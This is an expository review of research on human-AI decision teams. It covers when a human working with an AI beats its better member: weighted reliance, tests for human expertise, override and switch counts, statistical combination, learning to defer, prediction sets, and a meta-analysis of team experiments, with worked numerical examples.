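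The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but the probabilities. A radiologist deciding whether to accept an AI's advice can look at the scan again, which may help her decide whether to believe the AI or her own judgment, although the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

Finally, whether a team is complementary depends on the metric. In the same 100 cases, each member has a Brier score of 0.108, while the average of their probabilities scores 0.079 (lower is better). Averaging is therefore complementary by the Brier score, but it is less accurate than either member. Peng and colleagues point out that, under squared error, an average never does worse than the worst member.

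### Weights that vary from case to case

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) study how much a team should rely on each member for different kinds of case. They assume that the team's average loss on each kind of case lies between the human's and the AI's, so it can be written as a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the human's loss.

In the main example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. They are off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm is off by 0.50. The patients are of two equally common types, and the team gives the doctor's grade a weight of 0.25 for type 1 and 0.75 for type 2.

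| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences: type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Small differences: type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.53** |
| Large differences: type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Large differences: type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.45** |

The weights and the members' average losses are the same in both halves of the table, but the team beats the algorithm only when the members' strengths differ more. When the algorithm is the better member, complementarity requires

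(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h)

Here H and A are the average losses of the human and the algorithm, and h and a are their losses on a given type of case. The left side is the loss added by relying at all on the human, who is the weaker member. The right side is the benefit of relying on her more where she does comparatively well. With large differences, the added loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the benefit is 0.175, so the team gains 0.05. With small differences, the benefit is only 0.100, and the team does worse by 0.025.

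If the weight is the same for every type of case, the covariance is zero and the team cannot beat the algorithm. Complementarity is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

A team can achieve complementarity even when its members' losses are correlated. In another of their examples, the doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. Both have higher losses on type 1, as they might if those images were blurry, but with the same weights the team's average loss is again 0.45. Complementarity depends on whether the gap between the members' losses varies and whether the team's weights change with it.

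The result about constant weights applies to weights on losses, not on predictions. The average in the previous example always gave each member's probability a weight of one half, yet it had a better Brier score than either member. Because the score squares each error, the loss of an average is smaller than the average of the losses whenever the two predictions differ. For numerical estimates, an average can even beat both members on a single case. If a house is worth $500,000 and the two estimates are $450,000 and $550,000, their average is exactly right.

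When the outcome is yes or no, a probability between the two members' probabilities cannot be closer to the truth on a single case than the better member's, because the truth is always 0 or 1. Ferrario proves that, for a wide range of scores, no rule that stays between the members' probabilities can beat picking the better member's probability in each case. A rule could do so only by giving a probability outside that range, such as 90% when the members say 70% and 80%.

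Donahue and colleagues also prove that a complementary team cannot reduce the loss for every type of case compared with the human alone. To do so, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every type, which would make complementarity impossible. In the table, the loss for type 2 patients is higher with the team (0.46) than with the doctor alone (0.35). A team that relied entirely on the doctor for these patients would avoid this increase, but it would only match her. If the types of case correspond to groups such as age or ethnicity, a hospital should therefore check which groups get worse predictions when the average improves.

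### Tests for human expertise

A hospital considering automation has to find out whether its doctors can add anything to the algorithm's predictions. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's is not enough, because a doctor may predict less accurately overall and still know something the algorithm's inputs leave out, such as what a patient has told her.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for such knowledge called ExpertTest. It works as follows:

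1. Find pairs of cases that look the same in the algorithm's inputs.
2. In each pair, swap the expert's two predictions with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate the expert's score on the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often the shuffled predictions score at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert uses only what is in the inputs, she cannot tell the two cases in a pair apart, and swapping her predictions should not change their accuracy on average. If swapping nearly always makes them less accurate, she must be using information that is not in the inputs.

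Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors' decisions were right only 55% of the time, because they admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing serious cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with almost the same sensitivity (98%, compared with 99% for the doctors).

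The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and discharged the one who did not. They had done the reverse in 2 pairs, and in the other 956, swapping the two decisions would have made no difference to accuracy. If the doctors had been guessing within pairs, the split would have been about even, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 random shuffles of the decisions would produce one this uneven. The doctors therefore seem to have known something about the patients beyond the nine characteristics. It may have been whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the risk score does not include.

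The test shows only that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from those nine characteristics, and an algorithm with the full medical record might have that information too. The doctors' decisions may also have affected the recorded outcomes. For example, a discharged patient who needed treatment but survived and did not return within 30 days would count as correctly discharged. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small, because they could see readmissions and because specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on treatment.

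Extra information also does not guarantee complementarity. In the running example, the human's answers carry information, because the AI is right in 92% of the cases where she agrees with it (60 of 65) and in 57% of those where she disagrees (20 of 35). A test that used the AI's answers as the inputs should detect this information, given enough cases. But her answers alone cannot raise the ideal agent's score above 80.

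Exact matches are rare in complex data such as X-rays. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) therefore look for groups of cases that no algorithm in a chosen set can tell apart, and check whether experts can. They tested eight leading algorithms and three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, taking the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the truth. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good overall at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms diagnosed the condition in the same 148 patients, some of whom did not have it. The three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of these misdiagnosed patients.

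Alur, Raghavan and Shah conclude that radiologists outperform every algorithm on this group. They measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the diagnoses and the truth, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same diagnosis. By plain accuracy, however, the radiologists did little or no better than the algorithms. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. The algorithms diagnosed it in every patient, so they were right on 106. The three radiologists were right on 107, 97 and 107, because they also missed some real cases. The radiologists had information that the algorithms lacked, but following their diagnoses would have been worthwhile only if a false alarm was worse than a missed diagnosis, or if a rule used their opinions more selectively.

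*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to college advisers, who choose which students to help instead of making predictions. The test checks whether advisers' actions are related to students' later results after accounting for administrative data. This relationship is harder to interpret than the one in the hospital study, because an adviser's help may itself change the student's results.

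### Human correction and algorithmic correction

Information helps only if the final decisions use it. Campagner and colleagues examine this with the same eight combinations of right and wrong answers as Schemmer and colleagues. Here are the counts for Teams A and B.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final decision | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
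| Wrong | Right | Wrong (bad override) | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (good switch) | 14 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (bad switch) | 6 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (good override) | 9 | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 |

An override means that the human keeps her answer against the AI's advice, and a switch means that she changes to the AI's answer. Campagner and colleagues define two conditions:

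- Human correction: good overrides outnumber bad overrides.
- Algorithmic correction: good switches outnumber bad switches.

They prove that if a team accepts every answer on which the human and the AI agree, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. The proof is a matter of counting. For such a team, the earlier formula for the gain over the AI becomes

Team − AI = good overrides − bad overrides

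In the same way, the team's score can differ from the human's only where she switches, so

Team − human = good switches − bad switches

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive. Team A meets this condition, with differences of 3 and 8. Team B does not, because its difference for human correction is −1, although its other difference is 4.

Testing for complementarity requires comparing the team only with its better member, which means checking human correction if the AI is better and algorithmic correction if the human is better. If the team sometimes rejects answers on which the human and the AI agree, both equations need an extra term equal to the number of shared errors the team corrects minus the number of shared correct answers it replaces with wrong ones.

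The theorem helps identify which decisions to examine when a team falls short, but it cannot be used to predict whether a new team will succeed. Team B's human, for example, should examine her overrides, because her switches already do more good than harm.

The theorem also shows that appropriate reliance does not guarantee complementarity. Campagner and colleagues define reliance as appropriate if people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. Team B meets both requirements: it accepted right advice 11 times and rejected it 9 times, and it rejected wrong advice 8 times and accepted it 7 times. It still does worse than the AI, because complementarity depends on whether good overrides (rejections of wrong advice) outnumber bad ones (rejections of right advice), and Team B made 8 good overrides and 9 bad ones. Schemmer and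 colleagues use a stronger definition of appropriate reliance, which includes complementarity.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions on seven sets of clinicians' diagnoses, all collected with a human-first protocol. The AI was real for the spinal X-rays and colorectal videos and simulated for the rest.

| Dataset | Good / bad overrides | Good / bad switches | Human | AI | Team |
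|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel lesions | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 77% | 73% | 80% |
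| Spinal X-rays | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 79% | 78% | 88% |

These are the counts as printed, and some totals do not match the study descriptions. For instance, twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the knee counts add up to 1,548.

Algorithmic correction held in all seven datasets, so every team beat its human members alone. The teams in the last three datasets in the table also beat the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was the better member and human correction did not hold, although for small-bowel lesions the difference between 336 and 350 is small enough to be due to chance.

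The ulcerative colitis team achieved complementarity without appropriate reliance. Its members rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. But they were better than the AI to begin with, so making slightly more good switches than bad ones was enough. They also corrected 52 errors they had shared with the AI and abandoned 15 correct answers they had shared with it, which together account for more than half of their gain.

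In all four failures, clinicians often overrode the AI, but too many of their overrides were wrong. The knee radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and clinicians in the other three failures did so in 68% to 74% of disagreements. These counts do not support Campagner and colleagues' explanation of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. The colorectal endoscopists faced a weaker AI and still switched to its answer in 53% of disagreements. A simpler explanation is that a stronger AI is right in most disagreements, so people who usually keep their own answers will make more bad overrides than good ones unless they choose well when to override.

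The same two datasets show that a high ceiling does not guarantee complementarity. In the knee study, the correlation between the errors of the radiologists and the AI was only about 0.04, and perfect selection would have scored 95%, but the team scored 77%, less than the AI alone. In the colorectal study, the correlation was about 0.36 and the ceiling was 87%, yet the team beat its better member by three points. The low correlation in the knee study may be partly because the AI was simulated. Some of the scans that were difficult for the radiologists would probably also be difficult for a real AI.

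## Combining or dividing predictions by rule

The knee radiologists studied by Campagner and colleagues did worse than the AI alone because they too often overrode it when it was right. Three kinds of system give people less freedom to override the AI. A statistical model can combine the human's and the AI's answers into one, a deferral rule can assign each case to one or the other, and a prediction set can limit the person to a short list of answers. All three depend on records of past cases.

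### Statistical combination

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a simple way to merge two answers. It needs the AI's probability for each possible answer, and a table of how often the human gives each answer when a particular one is true. Bayes' rule then combines them:

P(y is true, given that the human answers h) ∝ P(human answers h when y is true) × AI's probability of y

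Suppose an AI thinks a blurry photograph probably shows a cat, and the human answers "dog".

| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's probability | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| How often the human calls this animal a dog | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Product | 0.025 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Combined probability | 11% | 53% | 36% |

The combined answer is "fox", which neither of them gave, because the human rarely mistakes a cat for a dog but often mistakes a fox for one. A rule like this can therefore realize some of what Hemmer and colleagues call collaborative potential, which can't be done by choosing between the two answers.

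The calculation assumes that the human's and the AI's errors are independent given the true answer. If they aren't, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a disease at 80%, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time reads the same scan and agrees. The formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. But if the doctor noticed only what the AI had already taken into account, the chance is still 80%.

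Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that estimates this overlap. It works as follows:

1. For each image and each possible label, the human and the AI each have a hidden score, which tends to be higher for the true label.
2. The human's and the AI's scores for the same label may be correlated, and the model estimates the correlation ρ from the data.
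3. The AI reports a probability for every label. The human gives one label and a confidence of low, medium or high, from which the model infers her hidden scores.
4. After fitting images with known answers, the model calculates the probability of each label for new images.

The researchers took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of noise. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people and ran five image-recognition networks on the same pictures. The correlation was about 0.4 between a human and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

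They then compared each human-AI pair with a pair of humans and a pair of AIs, all combined by the same model. This differs from testing whether a pair beats its better member. A human paired with a somewhat less accurate AI could beat two humans, and an AI paired with a somewhat less accurate human could beat two AIs. Human-AI pairs that included AlexNet, an early network that performed poorly on these images, did not always win.

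Their formulas show how close the two members must be. Let s measure how well a member's scores separate the true label from the others. The accuracy of a pair rises with r, where

- for a human and an AI, r = √[(s_H² + s_AI² − 2ρ s_H s_AI) / (1 − ρ²)]
- for two humans or two equally good AIs, r = s × √[2 / (1 + ρ)]

Steyvers and colleagues use correlations of 0.33 between a human and an AI, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two AIs. If every member has s = 1, r is 1.23 for the mixed pair, 1.11 for two humans and 1.08 for two AIs. If the AI is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, these correlations imply that the mixed pair is more accurate than either two humans or two AIs only when the human is right between about 73% and 86% of the time.

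Beating the better member is easier. By the first formula, a mixed pair never does worse than its better member, and matches that member only when the weaker member's s is exactly ρ times the stronger's. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem by Peng and colleagues, because the formula assumes exact knowledge of how the two members err together, which in practice can only be estimated.

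Confidence ratings also improve accuracy. On the noisiest images, the full model was right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the human's confidence and to 70.1% without the AI's. It was 63.6% in a version that left out both, along with information about which labels each member tends to confuse. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort and improved accuracy, although it helped less than having the AI's probabilities.

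Later work has tested when such combinations help. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) adapts the model to newer human and machine judgments. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied the simpler method from 2021 to the same photographs. They varied how well calibrated the AI was and found that the best-calibrated AI never produced the best combination. This happens because the method counts the same evidence twice. If the AI's probabilities already reflect everything in the picture, any useful human answer pushes the combined probability too far.

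The result was the opposite when the team members had different information. In an experiment on skin lesions, a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, while the AI saw only the image. The best-calibrated AI then gave the best combination. Whether the person knows something the AI doesn't therefore matters a great deal for the simple method.

Results with language models are mixed. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written medical cases and found that groups combining physicians with language models beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. In a tournament on forecasting the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from any pairing of a human with a language model. Adding weaker forecasters to strong ones generally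 made the predictions worse, as one would expect if the gap in accuracy was too wide.

### Learning to defer

A deferral rule decides who will answer before it knows what the human would say. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named the problem of finding a good rule "learning to defer". The aim is to minimise the loss of the whole team:

Team loss = average over cases of [(1 − r) × AI's loss + r × human's loss]

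Here r is 1 if the rule sends the case to the human and 0 if the AI decides. An older approach, rejection learning, assigns the same fixed penalty to every case the AI passes to the human, as though the human were equally good at all of them. Madras and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent only if the human is equally good at all of these cases.

Their example is an AI that detects melanoma and is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Sending those cases to a doctor could lead to more errors, because the doctor may be even worse at them. The following figures for three patients are invented.

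| | AI's chance of error | Doctor's chance of error | Defer when the AI is unsure | Defer when the doctor is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mole | 5% | 10% | AI | AI |
| Mole on scarred skin | 40% | 15% | Doctor | Doctor |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 40% | 50% | Doctor | AI |
| **Expected errors** | **0.85** | **0.75** | **0.70** | **0.60** |

The AI is equally unsure about the last two patients, so its uncertainty can't show which of them the doctor should see.

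Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule sends a case to the human whenever her chance of being right is at least as high as the AI's. They also show how to train the AI and the rule together, by treating "defer" as another answer the AI can choose. An AI with limited data or capacity can then concentrate on the cases the human finds hard. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained team was right 70.1% of the time. The figure was 62.3% when the researchers trained the AI and a model of the expert separately and deferred to whichever was more confident.

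A rule can't use information that only the human has. Suppose a patient is ill if exactly one of two signs is present, and each sign occurs independently in half of all patients. The AI can see only the first sign and the doctor only the second. Each is right half the time, and dividing the patients between them doesn't improve on that, however it is done. Anyone who knew both signs would always be right. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses an example with this structure to argue that systems should sometimes ask the expert for information instead of handing over the decision.

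Even without hidden information, a rule may fail to identify the cases where the human is better. In the study by Xu and colleagues, rules based on confidence assigned roughly 93% to 99% of the questions to the AI, so they could gain very little. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Deferral curves and the accuracy of people on hard cases

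Researchers evaluate deferral by plotting the team's accuracy against the share of cases that go to people. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which ranks cases by how strongly the rule favours deferring them and then sends a growing share to the human, starting with the highest ranked. The baseline is random routing, which gives a straight line from the AI's accuracy to the human's.

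To illustrate the curve, suppose 20 of the 100 images in the running example are blurred. These 20 consist of the 10 disagreements described earlier, 6 images that both members get right and 4 that both get wrong. The human is right on 14 of the 20 and the AI on 8.

| Share sent to the human | Blurred images first | Random routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 83 | 79.5 |
| 20% | 86 | 79 |
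| 50% | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| 100% | 75 | 75 |

The curve peaks when 20% of cases go to the human. Beyond that, the human is also sent sharp images, which the AI reads better. A hospital whose staff could read only 10% of the scans would reach only 83.

The human is right on 75% of cases overall but only 70% of the blurred ones. Predicting the team's score from the overall figure gives 87 instead of 86. The error can be larger relative to the benefit, as in Mozannar and Sontag's results. They simulated a typical annotator by drawing from the labels that 50 online workers had given each of 10,000 small pictures. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall.

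| | Joint training | Comparing confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to the human | 48% | 21% |
| AI's accuracy on the cases it kept | 99.2% | 96.1% |
| Team's accuracy | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Human's accuracy on her cases, as implied by the rows above | 93% | 91% |

With joint training, a prediction based on the overall figure of 95.2% would have put team accuracy at 97.3%, about two points above the human alone. The actual gain was about one point. The method that compared confidence did slightly worse than sending every picture to the human.

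A team with a good curve can also make more errors on one group than on another. In another of their experiments, which involved flagging offensive tweets, the AI's false-alarm rate differed by 22.6 percentage points between tweets in African-American English and other tweets, while the simulated moderator's differed by only 3. When a rule divided the tweets between the AI and the moderator by confidence, the team's gap was 44.9 points, about twice the AI's.

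Once a deferral system is in use, nobody records what the human would have said about the cases she never sees. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, explain what an evaluator can still measure. If the AI's answers are available for every case, the evaluator can compare them with the human's on the deferred cases. In the example, deferral raised the number of right answers from 8 to 14. If each case has only one answer, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold, assuming that neither the human's accuracy nor the AI's jumps at that point.

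The second method measures the effect only near the threshold. If the hospital has set the threshold to maximise accuracy, the human and the AI should be about equally accurate there, so the measured effect should be close to zero. Deferral could still be useful, because its benefit comes from cases further from the threshold.

### Deferral in breast screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoDoC, a deferral system that learns from past cases the ranges of the AI's score in which clinicians are more reliable than the AI. On records from a British breast screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the standard process, in which two readers assess each scan and further readers may settle disagreements. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers.

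These results rely on judgments that clinicians had made while reading every scan, and clinicians might judge differently if they saw only the scans the system sent them. In the German screening data, radiologists reading only the scans that the software did not tag as normal would have encountered about 14 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.2. That higher rate may make radiologists more willing to recall women, which would change the numbers of both false positives and missed cancers.

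### Prediction sets

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, propose a system in which the person always makes the final choice, but only from a list that the AI has shortened. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists with a known chance of including the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, a simple version works as follows:

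1. Take past cases with known answers that the AI did not learn from.
2. Record the probability that the AI gave to the true answer in each one.
3. Find the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach.
4. For each new case, list every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will contain the right answer. This guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so the percentage may be lower for a particular disease or group of patients.

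A person confined to the list must be wrong whenever it omits the truth. Her accuracy is therefore the coverage multiplied by how often she is right when the list does contain the truth. With invented figures:

| Coverage | Right when the list contains the truth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (long lists) | 80% | 79.2% |
| 95% | 88% | 83.6% |
| 85% (short lists) | 94% | 79.9% |

The best coverage depends on how much shorter lists help people, so designers need to measure or model people's choices. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) tested this with 2,751 participants. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who were free to choose any answer. Choosing an answer outside the list can help only when the list omits the right one, and people would have to recognise those cases.

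Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, but with no guarantee of how often the pair would include the correct answer. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's first answer was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance. Participants tended to favour the first answer even when the second was correct.

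Conformal lists may not be the best ones for people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that finding the best lists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But in tests with mathematical models of experts instead of real people, a simple step-by-step search consistently beat conformal prediction.

The lists can also be used to decide which cases go to experts, as in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025). A stricter guarantee generally makes the lists longer and sends more cases to people, so the team's accuracy approaches that of the best expert. A looser guarantee leaves more cases to the AI. The team was more accurate than both the best expert and the AI alone across a range of settings in between.

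### Data, stability and responsibility

| | Combination | Deferral | Prediction sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past human predictions | Needed, ideally on the same cases as the AI's | Needed for at least a sample of cases | Not needed for the guarantee, but needed to choose the best coverage |
| What must stay stable | How each member errs, and how their errors overlap | Which member is better on which cases | The AI's accuracy and the way people use the lists |
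| Who gives the final answer | The formula, which may choose an answer nobody gave | The human or the AI, depending on the case | The human, from the AI's list |

The need for past human predictions is becoming easier to meet. In the picture experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of their 55,000 training images, and trained a model to predict which of the rest the human would get wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists later methods that work with few human labels, choose among several experts, or adapt to experts who are new to the system.

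Stability is harder to ensure, because people learn, tire and change jobs, and a hospital may replace its AI. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a rule that keeps learning while three experts come and go and gradually become good at different categories. The system can also affect people's performance. Palomba and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on spotting animals in photographs, in which the team's results depended on how the system notified people that it had deferred a case.

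If someone must answer for each decision, deferral is the clearest problem, because no person has looked at the cases the AI keeps. With a combined prediction, a doctor may have to defend a diagnosis she did not make. A doctor who uses a prediction set chooses the diagnosis from the AI's list, but she can't fairly be blamed if the list left out the right one.

The tie-breaking rule tested by Berger and colleagues avoids much of this. At least one human has independently reached every final answer, and the rule needs no past data. In their ten datasets, when the AI was right and the first human disagreed, the second human sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice switched to it 34% of the time. The second human was worse at rejecting wrong AI answers, rejecting 47% of them compared with 80% for people who received advice. At these rates, the tie-breaking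 rule would score about 81 on the running example and an advised human about 79, compared with 80 for the AI alone. The rule would require a second human judgment on 35 of the 100 cases.

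## How often complementarity appears in experiments

In most published experiments on human-AI teams, an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools these experiments and finds that, on average, such teams do not beat their better member. Results differ so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform.

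### Selection and pooling

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the papers they accepted. A paper qualified only if it reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several designs or used several measures.

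The researchers converted each comparison into an effect size, Hedges' g. Effect sizes from the same experiment tend to be similar, so the researchers used a three-level model. It accounts for chance variation in each result, differences between results within an experiment, and differences between experiments.

| Team compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
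| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scores 2.3 points less than its better member. This average loss doesn't depend on any single paper, since leaving out one at a time gives values of g from −0.28 to −0.19. The gain over humans alone is less certain because gains were larger in smaller experiments, which would happen if small experiments with disappointing results often went unpublished.

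The team still beat its better member in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes that compared accuracy on decision tasks. Some of these wins were probably due to chance, and many came from the same experiments, so 44% is only a rough estimate of how often complementarity occurs.

The results also vary too widely for the average to be very informative. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation between effect sizes (I² = 97.7%). The estimated variance of the true effects is 1.19, or a standard deviation of 1.09. If the true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, a range that includes both very poor and very good teams.

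### Type of task and the stronger member

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for moderators, meaning features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. Two stood out.

| | Effect sizes | Team against better member (g) | Team against human alone (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
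| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |

Prediction tasks are decision tasks, in which people choose from a set of options or give a number. In creation tasks, people produce something open-ended, such as a text. The researchers suggest that creation tasks suit teams because they mix inventive work with routine work, which an AI can take over. The average for creation tasks could be zero, but its difference from the average for decision tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

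The contrast between decision and creation tasks is less sharp when decision tasks are divided by type of answer. Compared with their better member, teams did worst on numerical estimates (g = −0.81) and yes-or-no questions (−0.53). On questions with several categories, they did about as well as their better member (0.11), which is close to the result for creation tasks. Having only two possible answers may therefore matter more than being asked to decide, although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

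Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Whether the human or the AI was stronger also does not explain most of the variation. Among the 249 effect sizes where the AI was stronger, the variance of the true effects was 1.25, as large as in the whole sample. If we again assume a normal distribution, teams would still beat a stronger AI in about a third of settings.

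### Two explanations for the advantage of stronger humans

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one study to explain why teams do better when the human is stronger. One task used fake hotel reviews (human 55%, AI 73%, team 69%) and the other used bird images (human 81%, AI 73%, team 90%). They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people who could barely recognise fake reviews would also struggle to recognise when the AI's advice about them was wrong.

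A simpler explanation is that the weaker people are relative to the AI, the more they must improve to achieve complementarity. On the bird images, people outperformed the AI, so any improvement counted. On the hotel reviews, they had to improve by more than 18 points but gained only 14, even though this was more than the 9 points they gained on the birds. In the pooled results, people also gained more from a stronger AI but still fell short of it.

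The running example of 100 cases shows that this pattern can arise without any difference in judgment. In the ten datasets used to test the tie-breaking rule, people switched to right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Suppose the human does both at these rates in the original example and in a reversed version, where she scores 80 alone and the AI scores 75.

| | AI stronger | Human stronger |
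|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75 | 80 |
| AI alone | 80 | 75 |
| Team | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| Gain over the human | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Gain over the better member | −1.2 | 1.1 |

She is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both versions, but the team is complementary only when she is the stronger member. She usually keeps her own answer, so the team's score stays close to hers and falls below the AI's when she is the weaker member.

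*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), the study behind the two tasks, provides a more direct test. Its 225 participants each judged 30 items from one of those tasks or from a third, classifying satellite images. The AI was simulated, with the same pattern of errors each time. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items of one difficult type and 1 of 5 of another. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw a warning about its accuracy whenever an item of a difficult type came up.

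On the satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If better judges know when to trust an AI, people should have gained from it here, but they gained nothing overall. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because they had little room to improve.

In the bird task, one of the difficult types consisted of two similar woodpeckers that the AI usually confused. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did significantly worse on these birds than people working alone. Although they were better than the AI at the task as a whole, they did not recognise where it was weak. People who received the warning did about as well on these birds as people working alone. The team scores of 90% for birds and 69% for hotel reviews appear to come from the groups that received warnings. In both tasks, only this group did significantly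 better than people working alone, and the result for birds was borderline (p = 0.048, with about 25 people per group).

Skill did seem to help people use the warnings. In the hotel task, the AI was weak on very short reviews and on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review could only be genuine or fake, participants could have reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning put its accuracy below 50%. If they had done this and followed the AI on the other reviews, they would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. But the warnings didn't significantly improve their answers on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. People who could tell the woodpeckers apart knew how to correct the AI.

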